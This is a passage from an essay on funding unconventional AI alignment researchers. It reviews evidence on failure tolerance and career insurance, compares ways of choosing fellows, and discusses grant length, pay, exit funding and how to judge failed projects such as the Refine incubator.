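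| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with a threat of early termination | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with compensation | 59% | 65% |

The threat of termination eliminated almost all the benefit of rewarding late success. Participants could meet the profit target by sticking to the original recipe, and many did. A researcher who can renew a grant by publishing safe papers faces the same temptation.

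The compensation was worth $2.50, or five rounds of the fixed wage, and seems to have undone part of the damage, but the evidence for this is weaker. The last column leaves out people whose games ended early, and when Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location after ten rounds, compensation made no statistically significant difference. It did lead people to try other locations more often, but that effect was only just significant.

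Participants on the experiment's late-reward scheme earned nothing for results in the first ten rounds, yet they spent more time on their decisions in those rounds than people on a fixed wage. Over the whole game they averaged 31 seconds a decision, against 24 for the fixed-wage group, and were more likely to keep careful notes. People will apparently keep working when failure isn't penalized if what they learn can earn them money later, at least in a session of about an hour.

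Under ordinary profit-sharing and under the threat of termination, the more risk-averse participants explored less and were less likely to find the best location. A fellowship with an early cut-off may therefore lose good ideas, particularly from cautious researchers.

*Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026, the registry still listed the trial as ongoing, with an end date in April.

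Evidence from real companies supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) measured venture capitalists' tolerance by their willingness to keep investing in companies that were doing badly. Among companies that later went public, those with more tolerant backers were significantly more innovative, especially where the risk of failure was high. Tian and Wang argue that this is not simply because tolerant investors choose more innovative companies. But the sample leaves out most of the companies that failed, so it cannot show how much money tolerant investors lost by waiting too long.

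### Insuring people against a failed venture

Two legal changes offer a more direct test of whether people take more risks when failure harms them less. Both concern starting a business, which is like pursuing an unconventional research agenda in that people who try it and then return to employment tend to end up on a worse career path.

Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016), in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, studied a Canadian reform that lengthened maternity leave. Women who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 could take up to a year off and return to their old jobs, while those who gave birth a day earlier had about 30 weeks in the average province. The two groups were otherwise alike, so a sudden difference between them at the cut-off date is good evidence of the reform's effect. Gottlieb and colleagues also subtracted any change among fathers, who rarely took the leave,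 to account for anything else that happened at the turn of the year.

Five years later, mothers with the longer leave were 1.9 percentage points more likely to get most of their income from self-employment. Only 4.2% of mothers in the sample did so, so this was an increase of about 45%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 80%. The extra businesses were mostly incorporated and had employees. The effect was larger in provinces that extended leave by more, and concentrated among women from industries where leaving to start a business and then coming back usually meant lower pay. This is what we would expect if fear for their careers had been holding them back.

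The reform also doubled the period of partial income support, from 25 weeks to 50. Gottlieb and colleagues found signs that income support alone made little difference, but they could not rule out that job protection works only when people also have some income.

In France, unemployed people who started a business used to lose their unemployment benefits, even if the business soon failed. A reform that took effect in 2001 let them keep their remaining entitlement for up to three years and topped up low earnings from the business to the level of their benefits.

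The reform helped only people who were unsure of success. Suppose someone receives €1,000 a month in benefits and has a business idea with an even chance of earning €2,000 a month or nothing. Under the old rules, starting the business offered the same average income as staying unemployed, but with far more risk. Under the new rules, the worst outcome was €1,000 a month, at least for a time. The reform made no difference to someone certain to earn €2,000.

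*Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) compared industries where one-person businesses were common, which the reform should have affected most, with industries where they were rare. The number of new firms grew by 14 percentage points more in the most exposed quarter of industries than in the least exposed quarter. The insurance had not drawn in a large number of weak entrepreneurs. The new firms started smaller, but they survived and grew about as well as those founded before the reform, and their founders were about as well educated.

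However, it created few jobs overall, because employment at small existing firms fell by 2.6%, offsetting most of the jobs at the new ones. The economy still gained something, because the new firms produced about €7,000 more per worker each year than the firms they displaced.

The French reform also avoided rewarding idleness, because unemployed people were already receiving benefits and the reform only removed a penalty for trying something. A fellowship cannot avoid the problem this way, because it pays a new stipend to people who would otherwise have had to earn a living.

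### What carries over to alignment research

People try more new things when failure harms them less, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. It held for laboratory participants, new mothers in Canada and unemployed people in France, and probably for elite biologists, so there is little reason to expect alignment researchers to be an exception. The Canadian results suggest that the effect will be strongest among people with good jobs to lose.

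They also suggest that employers can protect people cheaply, with little involvement from funders, by promising to take them back. Sweden requires employers to give workers up to six months' leave to start a business. For the engineer in the earlier example who leaves a $200,000 job for a one-year grant, a guaranteed return would remove the four-month gap and cut the cost of failure from about $126,700 to $60,000. A funder could ask applicants whether their employers would agree to this, and might prefer to time a grant around the leave.

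It is much less certain that the research would be as good. HHMI picked people with outstanding records, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to scientists in general. The French evidence is mildly reassuring about the quality of people insurance attracts, but customers soon find out whether a new business is any good, and nobody can test a theory of alignment that quickly.

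The HHMI investigators' advantage took four or five years to appear, so the benefits of a similar programme for alignment might also come too late if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Alignment theorists may be able to change direction faster than biologists because they do not have to staff a laboratory or breed mice, but these studies offer no evidence on that. A funder who copies HHMI should at least not judge the programme by its first two years.

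The same written terms would also protect an independent researcher less. An HHMI investigator who lost the appointment had two years to find other grants while still holding a university post, in a country with a very large public funder of biology. An independent researcher with an unusual framing has few other funders to turn to and no salary to fall back on. To protect that researcher as well as HHMI protected its investigators, a funder would need to offer more generous exit terms than HHMI did.

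HHMI's reviews would be even harder to copy. They depend on eminent scientists who can judge the work but are not HHMI investigators, and even in biology, Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the feedback would stay as good if the program grew much larger. If a research framing is so rare that it has no such reviewers, citations would be a poor substitute because they would mostly reflect how many people share the framing.

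## Choosing fellows and setting the length, pay and exit terms of a fellowship

A funder who wants to offer alignment researchers terms like HHMI's has to choose fellows without HHMI's pool of eminent reviewers. The funder also has to decide how long to support them, how much to pay them and what happens when the funding ends.

*Alignment Fellowship*, a forum post by a donor, raised most of these questions. The donor was considering paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they saw fit. The model was the Thiel Fellowship, which gave each recipient $200,000. The post builds on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that having to apply for money and justify their existence distracts many of the people who do the best work, and pushes them towards work that others can easily judge. The donor hoped to find people who were keen to work on existential risk but spent much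 of their time on something else because they needed the income.

The donor asked for advice, and the people who replied challenged most of the plan. The donor was still undecided when the discussion ended, and there is no public sign that the fellowship ever ran. (*AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) announces the separate eight-week scheme mentioned earlier.) The discussion therefore contains arguments about how to design a fellowship, but no results from running one.

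### Choosing the fellows

The donor planned to give every member of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, one vote to use or delegate. Members could nominate anyone, including themselves, and the top three nominees would get the money.

Choosing fellows by vote would probably work badly for candidates with unusual framings, even if nobody campaigned. Suppose 60% of voters share one framing and split their votes evenly among three candidates, while the other 40% are divided equally among eight framings, each with its own candidate. The first three candidates get 20% each and the other eight get 5% each, so the largest camp takes every place if there are three or fewer.

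People would campaign, too. One commenter, who had made many small grants and loved the basic idea, thought the vote would just replace applications with self-promotion. Researchers who lost would have wasted time on it, and the winners would partly be those best at winning votes. Another commenter thought a vote might be fine once, but that over several rounds people would learn to game it and start posting on the forum to get money.

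A commenter who writes as the gears to ascension suggested weighting opinions by trust. Participants would rate each other's taste in people, strategies and research, and separately estimate how much each person's agenda changes the chance of catastrophe. The EigenTrust algorithm would start with a few chosen raters, pass their weight on to the people whose taste they rate highly, and repeat this until the weights settled. Those weights would determine how much each person's estimates counted.

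This helps newcomers much more than a vote does. If someone with a tenth of all the trust gives half of it to an unknown researcher, that researcher receives 5% of the total, equivalent to 50 votes in an electorate of 1,000. But a group whose members rate only each other can take in trust from outside and never pass it on, and in the simplest version it eventually ends up with all the trust. The usual remedy is to return a fixed share to the starting raters in each round, which gives them lasting influence, so the result depends heavily on who they are. The gears to ascension wanted the starting raters to hold a wide range of views on how hard alignment is and what to do about it. The gears to ascension soon had a demonstration of the system working, though the questions still needed refining.

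Another suggestion was to use a prediction market to apply the judgement of a few busy experts, such as Wentworth, to more proposals than they could read. Traders would bet on which proposals the expert would find most promising, and the funder would back the top few unless the expert objected. This would be harder to game than a vote. But another commenter pointed out that the fellowship would then be choosing proposals by a prediction of the expert's opinion, and traders would lose money by backing any whose merits the expert would miss.

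A donor can also pick one person and trust them. The experienced grantmaker's favourite example was AISTOF, a fund whose donor asked a venture capitalist, JueYan, to find suitable grantees, then mostly left the decisions alone and read regular reports. The same grantmaker had paid about $12,000 for a mathematics PhD to spend roughly a year learning the field. That person discovered glitch tokens, odd strings of text that make language models behave erratically. The return was impressive, but a grantmaker's favourite success is weak evidence of how often such grants work.

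*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* illustrates what it is like to apply to a single grantmaker. Its pseudonymous writer has money to give through Lightcone Commons and would rather fund people seen doing good work than people with good applications. They are happy to back competent people who are still confused about what to do, which few institutions would offer. But they expect to fund almost no interpretability and consider work on evaluating models heavily overfunded. They plan to search for applications that contain "superintelligence risk" or "superintelligence alignment", so they may never read an application that describes the problem in other words. The writer's friends are eligible, but partners are not.

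Strong opinions like these matter less if a funder uses several pickers who disagree. If each of four pickers has an 80% chance of overlooking a particular framing, the chance that all four overlook it is 41% if their judgments are independent and 80% if they all think alike.

A secret committee seems the most promising proposal for a small fellowship. The funder asks about ten knowledgeable people who think differently from one another to nominate one candidate per place, with a short explanation. The funder keeps the nominators' names secret, even from one another, so candidates cannot lobby them. The funder then invites two or three full applications for each place and makes the final choice. For three places, the funder would read about 30 short statements and six to nine applications.

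The donor liked the secrecy but did not feel able to choose between the finalists, beyond a "vibe-check". Having the nominators vote would spare the donor that choice but bring back the original problem, because a framing with one supporter out of ten would lose. It might be better to draw three of the ten nominators at random and let each choose one fellow alone, which would give the lone supporter a 30% chance of being drawn. Nominators would still have to guess who could develop a promising new framing, which was also difficult for Refine, an earlier incubator for new approaches to alignment.

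| Selection method | Popularity contest | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Vote by forum members | Very likely, since candidates gain by campaigning | The largest camp can win every place |
| Trust-weighted ratings | Less likely, though candidates may court trusted raters | Depend on the starting raters |
| Market on an expert's opinion | Unlikely, but applicants may write to please the expert | Severe |
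| One trusted picker | Unlikely, but the picker's friends have an advantage | Severe with one picker, milder with several who disagree |
| Secret nominators | Unlikely | Depend on the nominators and on who chooses from their list |

A funder may be able to use an existing platform, Lightcone Commons, instead of building any of this. According to the launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, the organisers recruit people with strong track records to recommend grants, and nobody can veto a recommendation, but each funder decides what to pay for. The first round was to distribute about $20 million. Zvi notes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that individuals can apply, as well as charities and companies.

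The platform pays evaluators 2% of the amount they recommend. For a two-year fellowship worth $150,000, that is $3,000, which covers 50 hours of work at the $60 an hour EA Funds offered its grantmakers in 2023. For a $12,000 grant, it is $240, which covers four hours. An unknown researcher with a strange idea may take longer to assess than an established one, so a funder who wants evaluators to look for such researchers should probably pay a flat fee for each assessment.

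### How long to promise support

In about August 2023, Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher at Oxford and founder of the Effective Altruism Forum, argued on the forum for grants of two to five years. At the time, even very capable individuals usually got about 12 months. Carey thought longer grants would save applicants and evaluators time and let people plan further ahead. He thought the biggest benefit would be career security, particularly for older people and parents, and that providing it might cost less than raising salaries. He also argued that some people had for years won every grant they applied for, and would probably return any money they didn't need.

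Carey was mainly talking about people with a substantial track record. Carey agreed that newcomers change projects more often and need security less, so a single year seemed fine for them.

The argument for giving newcomers longer fellowships is that this kind of work takes a long time to learn. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, discusses "connectors", researchers who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He thinks the ideal programme for them would last 12 to 24 months. He says MATS is far from ideal for this because it is too short and chooses people to suit its mentors rather than for their own ideas. His view fits the earlier proposal to fund newcomers for at least two years and ask for few outputs. However, his figure is an estimate based on experience, and nobody has compared connectors trained for different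 lengths of time.

Requiring plans that are easy to explain also excludes many valuable projects. If a project's value is unrelated to how easy it is to explain to a funder, only 1% of projects will be in the top tenth for both. One of Carey's readers used this reasoning to suggest giving motivated researchers a basic income for several years.

Austin Chen of Manifund disagreed with Carey. A funder who gives one senior person $300,000 for three years cannot use that money to back someone better in the second and third years. This matters less when the funder is surer of the person at the start. Suppose each person the funder picks has a 20% chance of being excellent. Committing to one of them for three years buys an average of 0.6 years of excellent work. If the funder could tell for certain after each year whether the person was excellent, and replace them if not, the average would rise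 to 1.05 years. For an established researcher with an 80% chance of being excellent, the average would rise only from 2.4 years to 2.75.

So Chen's objection is strongest for newcomers, who may also need time before anyone can judge them. Annual reviews help only if the funder can recognise excellence after a year and researchers don't switch to easier questions to pass. Both are doubtful for an unconventional agenda. A reasonable compromise would be to give newcomers two years and reserve longer commitments for people whose thinking the funder already knows well.

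Chen also argued that people are least productive in the most secure jobs, such as those in government, tenured academia and large technology companies. S.E. Montgomery, who had moved away from grant-funded work largely for more security, replied that a lot of research links insecurity with worse health and lower productivity. Chen's comparison is weak evidence because these workplaces differ from start-ups in many ways other than job security.

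Aaron Scher raised the concern that a three-year grant makes it easier to carry on with a project out of habit, whereas having to reapply every year prompts people to consider doing something else. A funder can reduce this problem by making clear that the money is for the person, not the project, and by asking each fellow once a year what they would work on if they were starting again. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* points out that funding people and funding for a long time are separate choices. A funder could give someone a single year to do anything, or support one project for 20 years without asking for a report. Venture Research, Donald Braben's scheme for adventurous scientists, supported some projects for three years and others for ten.

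The most practical objection is that many funders do not have the money. Chen said that most, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, raised enough for the coming year, and that donors complained if funders held on to the money. Donors also change their minds about which causes to support. The Centre for Effective Altruism once let its community-building grantees renew for two years at a time, but soon dropped the option because its funding had become uncertain.

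A small funder can guarantee longer fellowships by supporting fewer people. With $300,000 in the bank, it could pay $75,000 a year to four fellows for one year or to two fellows for two years.

Chen preferred grants that continue month to month by default, with regular updates instead of a big renewal. Larks, a commenter, observed that many people prefer an ordinary job with two weeks' notice to a one-year contract they must reapply for. The contract guarantees about 50 more weeks of pay, but they expect the job to continue. Montgomery suggested a longer grant that either side could end by giving notice.

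A researcher working on a question that takes years to answer could easily come to treat monthly updates as deadlines. But the idea would work well after a guaranteed first period. For example, a funder might promise 18 months and then continue the grant indefinitely, with six months' notice before ending it. The fellow would always have at least six months' warning, and after the first year the funder would never owe a fellow more than six months' salary, which is $37,500 at $75,000 a year.

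### Whether AI timelines are too short for this

A two-year fellowship may be too long if AI is about to overtake human researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

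For a fellowship that starts in January 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast implies a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than the fellow at nearly everything by the start of the second year. Erdil's forecast implies about an 80% chance that an intelligence explosion will not have produced such AI by the time the fellowship ends.

Suppose a slow agenda is worth ten units if the fellow has time to finish it and nothing otherwise, while a series of quick projects is worth three units either way. The slow agenda is the better choice if the chance of having enough time is above 30%. That chance is clearly above 30% on Erdil's forecast but close to it on the AI Futures Project's shorter forecast, because the fellow needs time to finish the work and other people then need time to use it. A funder who accepts the shorter forecast should therefore want a finished slow agenda to be worth considerably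 more than three times as much as the quick projects.

Short AI timelines are a stronger reason to avoid slow research questions than to avoid long fellowships. A fellow with two years of pay and a free choice of topic can change course more easily than one on a one-year grant for a named project. If AI starts doing most alignment research during the first summer, for example, someone with that freedom can switch to working out which problems the AI systems should tackle. *My grantmaking strategy* expresses strong concern about superintelligence but still includes ambitious theory among its priorities, partly in case timelines turn out to be longer and partly because automated researchers might develop the theory further.

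The forecasts are a reason not to promise three or five years to someone starting now, unless the promise is mainly meant to provide security. They also make it more useful to set a fixed date for reconsidering the topic. After 12 months, the fellow and a mentor could discuss whether the question can still be answered in time to matter. The fellow's pay should not depend on the answer, or the fellow will have a reason to say yes.

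### Dividing $600,000

A budget of $600,000 would pay for three fellows at the Thiel amount of $200,000 over two years. The experienced grantmaker who replied to *Alignment Fellowship* recommended paying less to more people. The grantmaker thought about $75,000 a year would provide most of the benefit, and even $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years would be a great relief to many people.

The table compares the options, assuming purely for illustration that each full-time fellow has an independent 10% chance of an important success.

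| Plan | Total support | Chance of at least one success | Who is likely to be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fellows at $100,000 a year for two years | 6 person-years | 27% | Promising people who narrowly miss a place |
| Four fellows at $75,000 a year for two years | 8 person-years | 34% | People with families or large mortgages in expensive cities |
| Eight fellows at $25,000 a year for three years | 24 person-years, many of them part-time | 57%, or 34% if each fellow's chance is 5% | Anyone without savings, other income or somewhere cheap to live |

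If a fellow paid $25,000 has to spend half their time earning a living, and this halves their chance of success, the third plan does no better than the second. It could do worse for work that needs long periods of concentration. But it would suit someone who already lives cheaply, or who has a half-time job and mainly needs to know that a bad year won't ruin them.

An engineer who earns $200,000 and takes the fellowship full-time would give up $200,000 in salary under the first plan, $250,000 under the second and $525,000 under the third. The engineer in the earlier example spends $6,000 a month, or $72,000 a year, which pay of $75,000 before tax would not cover. Low pay therefore tends to select people with few commitments or wealthy families, as well as people who care a great deal about the work.

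The grantmaker saw some value in low pay as a filter, and thought people could do great work on little money if they lived outside a major hub. But low pay could lose more value than it saves. If a fellow's work is worth ten times their pay, and living near other researchers makes it 10% better, the improvement is worth as much as their salary.

Two replies suggested setting pay individually. One way is to start from each person's current salary, but this would pay an engineer far more than an equally good philosopher. Another is to tell candidates the total budget and ask how much each needs to work without distraction, explaining that asking for less leaves more for others. Modest people might ask for too little. A fixed salary with a published allowance for children and housing costs would be easier to defend and still bring in some people whom a flat $75,000 excludes.

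A funder can also combine the plans. Three fellows at $75,000 a year for two years and two with a safety net of $25,000 a year for three years would cost $600,000.

### Reviewing the work and ending support

Reviewers of a slow agenda have to assess how the fellow's thinking has developed, because there may be little else to assess. They could compare the fellow's notes from month 3 with those from month 18 and ask what changed and why. A fellow who is making progress should be able to name some earlier versions of the question that proved mistaken, and explain what would persuade them to abandon the current one.

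People disagree about how much contact with experiments to expect. PIBBSS, a programme that brings academics from other fields into AI safety, has supported a lot of exploratory theory, but its co-founder Nora Ammann was not entirely happy with its concrete research after two years. In a reply to Kidd, Ammann said she had seen many intriguing theories lead to nothing useful because their inventors could get no feedback from the world on whether they were on the right track. Adam Scholl, another commenter, found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work as depending on immediate feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, agreed that the methods behind new fields often look strange at first, but suspected that Carnot and Shannon had gained a lot from the engineering of their day.

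A sensible rule would be to ask what could have proved the fellow wrong so far, and to count a failed proof or a damaging counterexample as well as an experiment. If nothing in 18 months of work could have done so, that is a bad sign whatever the fellow's approach.

Two reviewers are better than one, but the rule for combining their opinions affects how many good fellows are renewed. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of recognising good work in an unfamiliar framing. A quarter of the good fellows will be renewed if both reviewers have to approve, and three-quarters if either can. Requiring only one approval also lets through more weak work, so the funder might use that rule for a one-year extension and require more agreement for anything longer.

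Fellows need to know the decision date from the start, and the funder has to keep to it. Elizabeth applied to Lightspeed Grants, a fast-moving programme, and got a positive answer within a week, but two months later she had not received the money. She thought reliability mattered more than speed. Another researcher misjudged the funding situation, applied late and had to stop safety research for a while after a rejection. That researcher could cope with large changes in income if given six months' warning.

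At months 12 and 16, a fellowship could also give fellows an honest estimate of their chance of renewal. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightspeed and later launched Lightcone Commons, offered to tell applicants how likely they were to be funded when decisions were late. A fellow who hears that the chance of renewal is 20% can start talking to employers without having to treat the project as finished.

Phase-down funding protects fellows who still have no job when the grant ends. At $75,000 a year, six months of it costs $37,500. If the funder declines to renew 70% of fellows, the expected cost is $26,250 per fellow, which adds 17.5% to the $150,000 cost of a two-year grant.

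Four fellows with exit pay would cost an expected $705,000 and at most $750,000, so a $600,000 budget is not enough. Three would cost at most $562,500. The funder can therefore support four fellows with no exit pay, or three with full exit pay and have $37,500 left for mentors or reviewers. Three seems better if the fellows have left secure jobs to pursue a framing few employers understand. If most of them could easily get work at an AI company, the fourth place is probably worth more than exit pay.

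An early renewal decision also gives the fellow time to find work, but the search then takes place during the grant. If the funder decides at month 20 and has a 70% chance of not renewing, it spends an expected $17,500 per fellow on job-hunting, the same expected cost as four months of exit pay. Exit pay lets the fellow finish the research and write it up, and lets the reviewers see the results. A funder who offers six months of exit pay could reasonably wait until month 22 to decide, which would still give the fellow eight months' notice.

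The funder must also decide whether exit pay stops when the fellow starts a new job. If it does, and the average search takes four months, the expected cost falls from $26,250 to $17,500. But the fellow then gains little from finding a job quickly. A lump sum costs more but preserves that incentive, and the fellow can use it to move to another city or retrain.

Funders sometimes pay for an orderly end to their support, at least for organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists grants of $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000, or 12.5%, was an "exit grant" for work outside the main projects the funder was supporting. One of Carey's readers suggested making something similar automatic, so that an organisation given $1 million one year would receive $200,000 the next. The same proportion would give a fellow paid $75,000 another $15,000,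 or less than two and a half months' pay. Individuals need a larger share over a shorter time, because an organisation can shrink gradually but a researcher can't easily live on a fifth of a salary.

### Multi-year support that already exists

A PhD is the main way to get several years of support for alignment research. Some people in the field see it as the obvious choice for a bright newcomer without a plan. A student usually has three to five years of funding, which is enough to try two or more ambitious agendas, and a supervisor who wants them to do well.

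A student's freedom depends mostly on the supervisor. Academic supervisors are rewarded when their students publish well-regarded papers and get good jobs, so even a friendly supervisor may steer a student away from a question that could take two years to define. The Vitalik Buterin fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, illustrates the difficulty of funding such work. When alignment researchers debated its conditions, they were light. Fellows needed a place on a PhD programme and an adviser who would support work on existential safety, and had to write a report of about one page a year. But the fellowship also asked for a technical description of the proposed research, which a student looking for a new framing could not honestly write.

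A critic who knew about a dozen of the professors connected with the institute guessed that one or two of them would really support exploratory work. Another critic would have recommended three or four, as long as they agreed in advance that the student did not have to publish. These are personal impressions, and the professors might disagree. Both critics thought a mathematics department might suit some of this work better than a machine learning group. A funder could help by telling the student and the supervisor in writing that academic recognition is welcome but is not the purpose of the money.

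The Cooperative AI Foundation supports PhD students who study how AI systems and people can cooperate. It chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants for 2026, or about 6% (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). All fellows get money for computing, conferences and wellbeing. A smaller group, called Scholars, also gets up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years.

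Fellows propose their own research, and some of it is unusual. One studies how language models handle decision theory puzzles, and another studies what to align AI with when alignment may itself change people's values. But the work has to fit the foundation's subject, and demonstrated academic excellence is one of its three selection criteria. The fellowship suits someone whose approach involves cooperation and who already has a strong academic record. An engineer without a degree in the area would probably have to look elsewhere.

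Postdoctoral fellowships give more independence than a PhD, but applicants need a PhD and usually a host at a university. Researchers who already lead their own work have few options, since large funders tend to ask for proposals on particular topics. One suggestion is to set up an organisation like an academic department, which would hire these researchers whatever their agenda and provide offices, visas and help with raising money. It would offer more security than a fellowship but would need continued funding.

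None of the schemes described here combines two years of full pay, a free choice of framing and paid time to leave, so a funder who offered all three would probably get some of it wrong.

### How such a fellowship could fail

If four fellows each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 66% chance that none of them succeeds. The funder therefore can't judge the fellowship by whether it has led to a breakthrough, and needs signs that appear sooner.

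If selection rewards fame or friendship, the fellows will be people who would have found money anyway. The funder can check by asking fellows, after they have accepted, what they would have done without the fellowship. It can also keep in touch with a few nominees who narrowly missed a place. If most of those nominees soon have similar funding elsewhere, the nominators aren't searching far enough beyond the people other funders would support.

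Blind spots are harder for fellows to see when they share them. A funder can test for this by asking each fellow to write down the assumption that would most damage their agenda if it proved false. If three of the four name the same assumption, the funder has made close to a single bet. The funder should also suspect shared blind spots if several fellows in a row studied with the same mentor or first met at the same office.

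Fellows may not believe the promise of freedom, especially in the first cohort, and may start writing low-risk papers a few months before the renewal decision. When the funder renews someone who has published nothing, it should tell the other fellows.

The opposite problem is that renewal becomes automatic. Reviewers get to know the fellows and don't want to hurt them, and the fellows' descriptions of their progress become vaguer. If the funder planned to renew 30% and has renewed everyone for two years, either the selection was far better than expected or the reviews have stopped working. Exit pay should make it easier for reviewers to say no, because they know the fellow will have an income for the next six months.

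The funder's own money may also run out. The warning signs are late payments, a missed decision date and second-year salaries that depend on a donation the funder hopes to receive. Before they resign from a job, fellows are entitled to ask whether the funder already has the money for the second year.

Exit terms that look generous may still leave former fellows without suitable work or enough income. The funder should check what every former fellow is doing and earning a year after their pay stops, including those whose agendas failed. People who are struggling are probably the least likely to answer a survey, so the funder should agree with fellows on how to stay in touch before they leave.

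## Judging and crediting a well-run project that failed

A funder who backs ideas with a 10% chance of success will mostly be reviewing failures. Some failed projects leave nothing useful. Others are designed and carried out well enough to produce an informative negative result, a finding that the approach does not work. A reviewer who can tell the difference can keep supporting a good researcher after dropping the failed idea.

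### Six questions for a reviewer

| Question | Where to look | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Was the question worth asking? | The original proposal | Nobody's plans depended on the answer |
| Did the researcher define failure in advance? | The proposal and early notes | The definition of success first appears in the final report |
| Could the method have detected success? | The design, the sample size and the comparisons | The project would probably have found nothing even if the idea were sound |
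| Did the work stop in time? | Dated notes | Months of work after the researcher had stopped believing in the idea |
| What does the result rule out? | The final report | "It doesn't work", with no conditions attached |
| Can others reuse it? | Code, data, proofs and notes | A stranger would have to start again |

People who know that a project failed tend to think its research question was less promising than they would have thought beforehand. So one reviewer could use the original proposal to answer the first three questions, without knowing the result, and another could read the final report and answer the rest.

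How much other researchers can learn about an approach from a failed project depends mostly on how likely the project was to detect a sound approach. Suppose an approach has a 30% chance of being sound. If the project would have detected a sound approach 90% of the time, its failure lowers that chance to about 4%. If it would have done so only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%.

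Reviewers should judge the researcher and the approach separately. Someone who shows in the first eight months of a two-year grant that an idea cannot work has saved 16 months, and the obvious reward is to let them spend that time on another question. Someone who used a weak method may still deserve support if nobody could have afforded a better one, but the funder shouldn't then treat the approach as refuted.

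### Refine

Conjecture, an AI company in London, ran Refine from August to October 2022 to try to produce researchers with unconventional framings, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Conjecture argued in its announcement that newcomers usually learned from established researchers and absorbed their view of the problem before they could form their own. Refine therefore gave its five participants a generalist mentor. They spent two weeks discussing how science makes progress and what makes alignment hard to study, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and revising them. The programme paid participants a stipend and covered their travel and housing.

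If discussion showed that an idea was irrelevant or had no clear way forward, Refine also expected the participant to write something about it before starting on another. This is an easy way to record negative results.

The organiser published a retrospective a few weeks after the programme ended. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scores the programme 0 out of 5 against its target of creating researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

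Refine's organiser blamed recruitment, selection and the programme itself. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and it had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. The organiser thought participants needed to want to start conceptual work immediately, cope with the strain of independent research, generate their own ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most did well on these, but every participant needed to improve on at least one. The programme spent too much time on the organiser's own ideas about method and on general feedback. The organiser would have preferred to start with a quick tour of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in it.

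These explanations are plausible, but one cohort of five cannot show which of them mattered. A linguist might have done no better in the same programme, and the participants might have done much better with a year instead of three months.

The result is also weak evidence about whether such a programme can work. If each participant had a 10% chance of developing a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would produce none more often than not. If each had a 50% chance, this would happen only 3% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a very high success rate, but a funder of long shots might be delighted with 10%. At that rate, the programme would need 29 participants for a 95% chance of at least one success. Three months and a few weeks is also a short time to judge an agenda that might take years.

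Refine did better at defining failure in advance. The launch announcement stated the aim and named five established researchers, including John Wentworth, who had agreed to look at some of the work and say whether it excited them. But it did not specify how many successes would be enough. Refine also aimed to increase both the number and the variety of conceptual researchers, while the final score counted only radical differences. The organiser was admirably strict, but an outsider cannot check the score, because the retrospective mentions positive and negative feedback from alignment researchers without reporting the five evaluators' individual verdicts.

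By the end, the organiser had also come to doubt Refine's goal of training people to find new research directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. The organiser thought this might make sense with plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas of their own, but had a research plan at Conjecture that seemed more neglected. That is a good reason for the organiser to stop running Refine, but a weaker one for a funder to stop looking for new framings, because a funder may have no research plan to pursue instead.

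Refine did not run a second cohort, partly for that reason and partly because doing it properly would have taken more work. MATS was also expanding and seemed willing to adopt some of Refine's ideas. When a commenter asked whether this left a gap, the organiser said MATS would probably not reach people with very different backgrounds, and hoped PIBBSS might.

### What Refine's score means for its participants

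The score of 0 out of 5 is a grade for the programme, but readers could easily mistake it for a grade for five people, especially since the launch announcement had named them. Someone who moves from research to building the field may have found the work they do best, and someone who decides to learn more first may have avoided a wasted year. These outcomes counted against Refine only because it aimed to produce something else.

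Participants said they would highly recommend Refine, and that it had been more useful than whatever they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and the organiser expected most or all of them to contribute to the field. These assessments are early and friendly, and they don't cover what the participants were doing or earning a few years later, but they show that a programme can miss its target without wasting its participants' time.

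In the launch announcement, the organiser acknowledged that constant evaluation can be corrosive, and planned to judge people during selection and in the final assessment while concentrating on helping them in between. A funder who publishes a similar assessment could also let participants read it first and add their own account. That would give participants something more useful than a zero to show future employers.

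### Google DeepMind's negative results

The case of sparse autoencoders is easier to judge, because researchers could test them against a simpler method.

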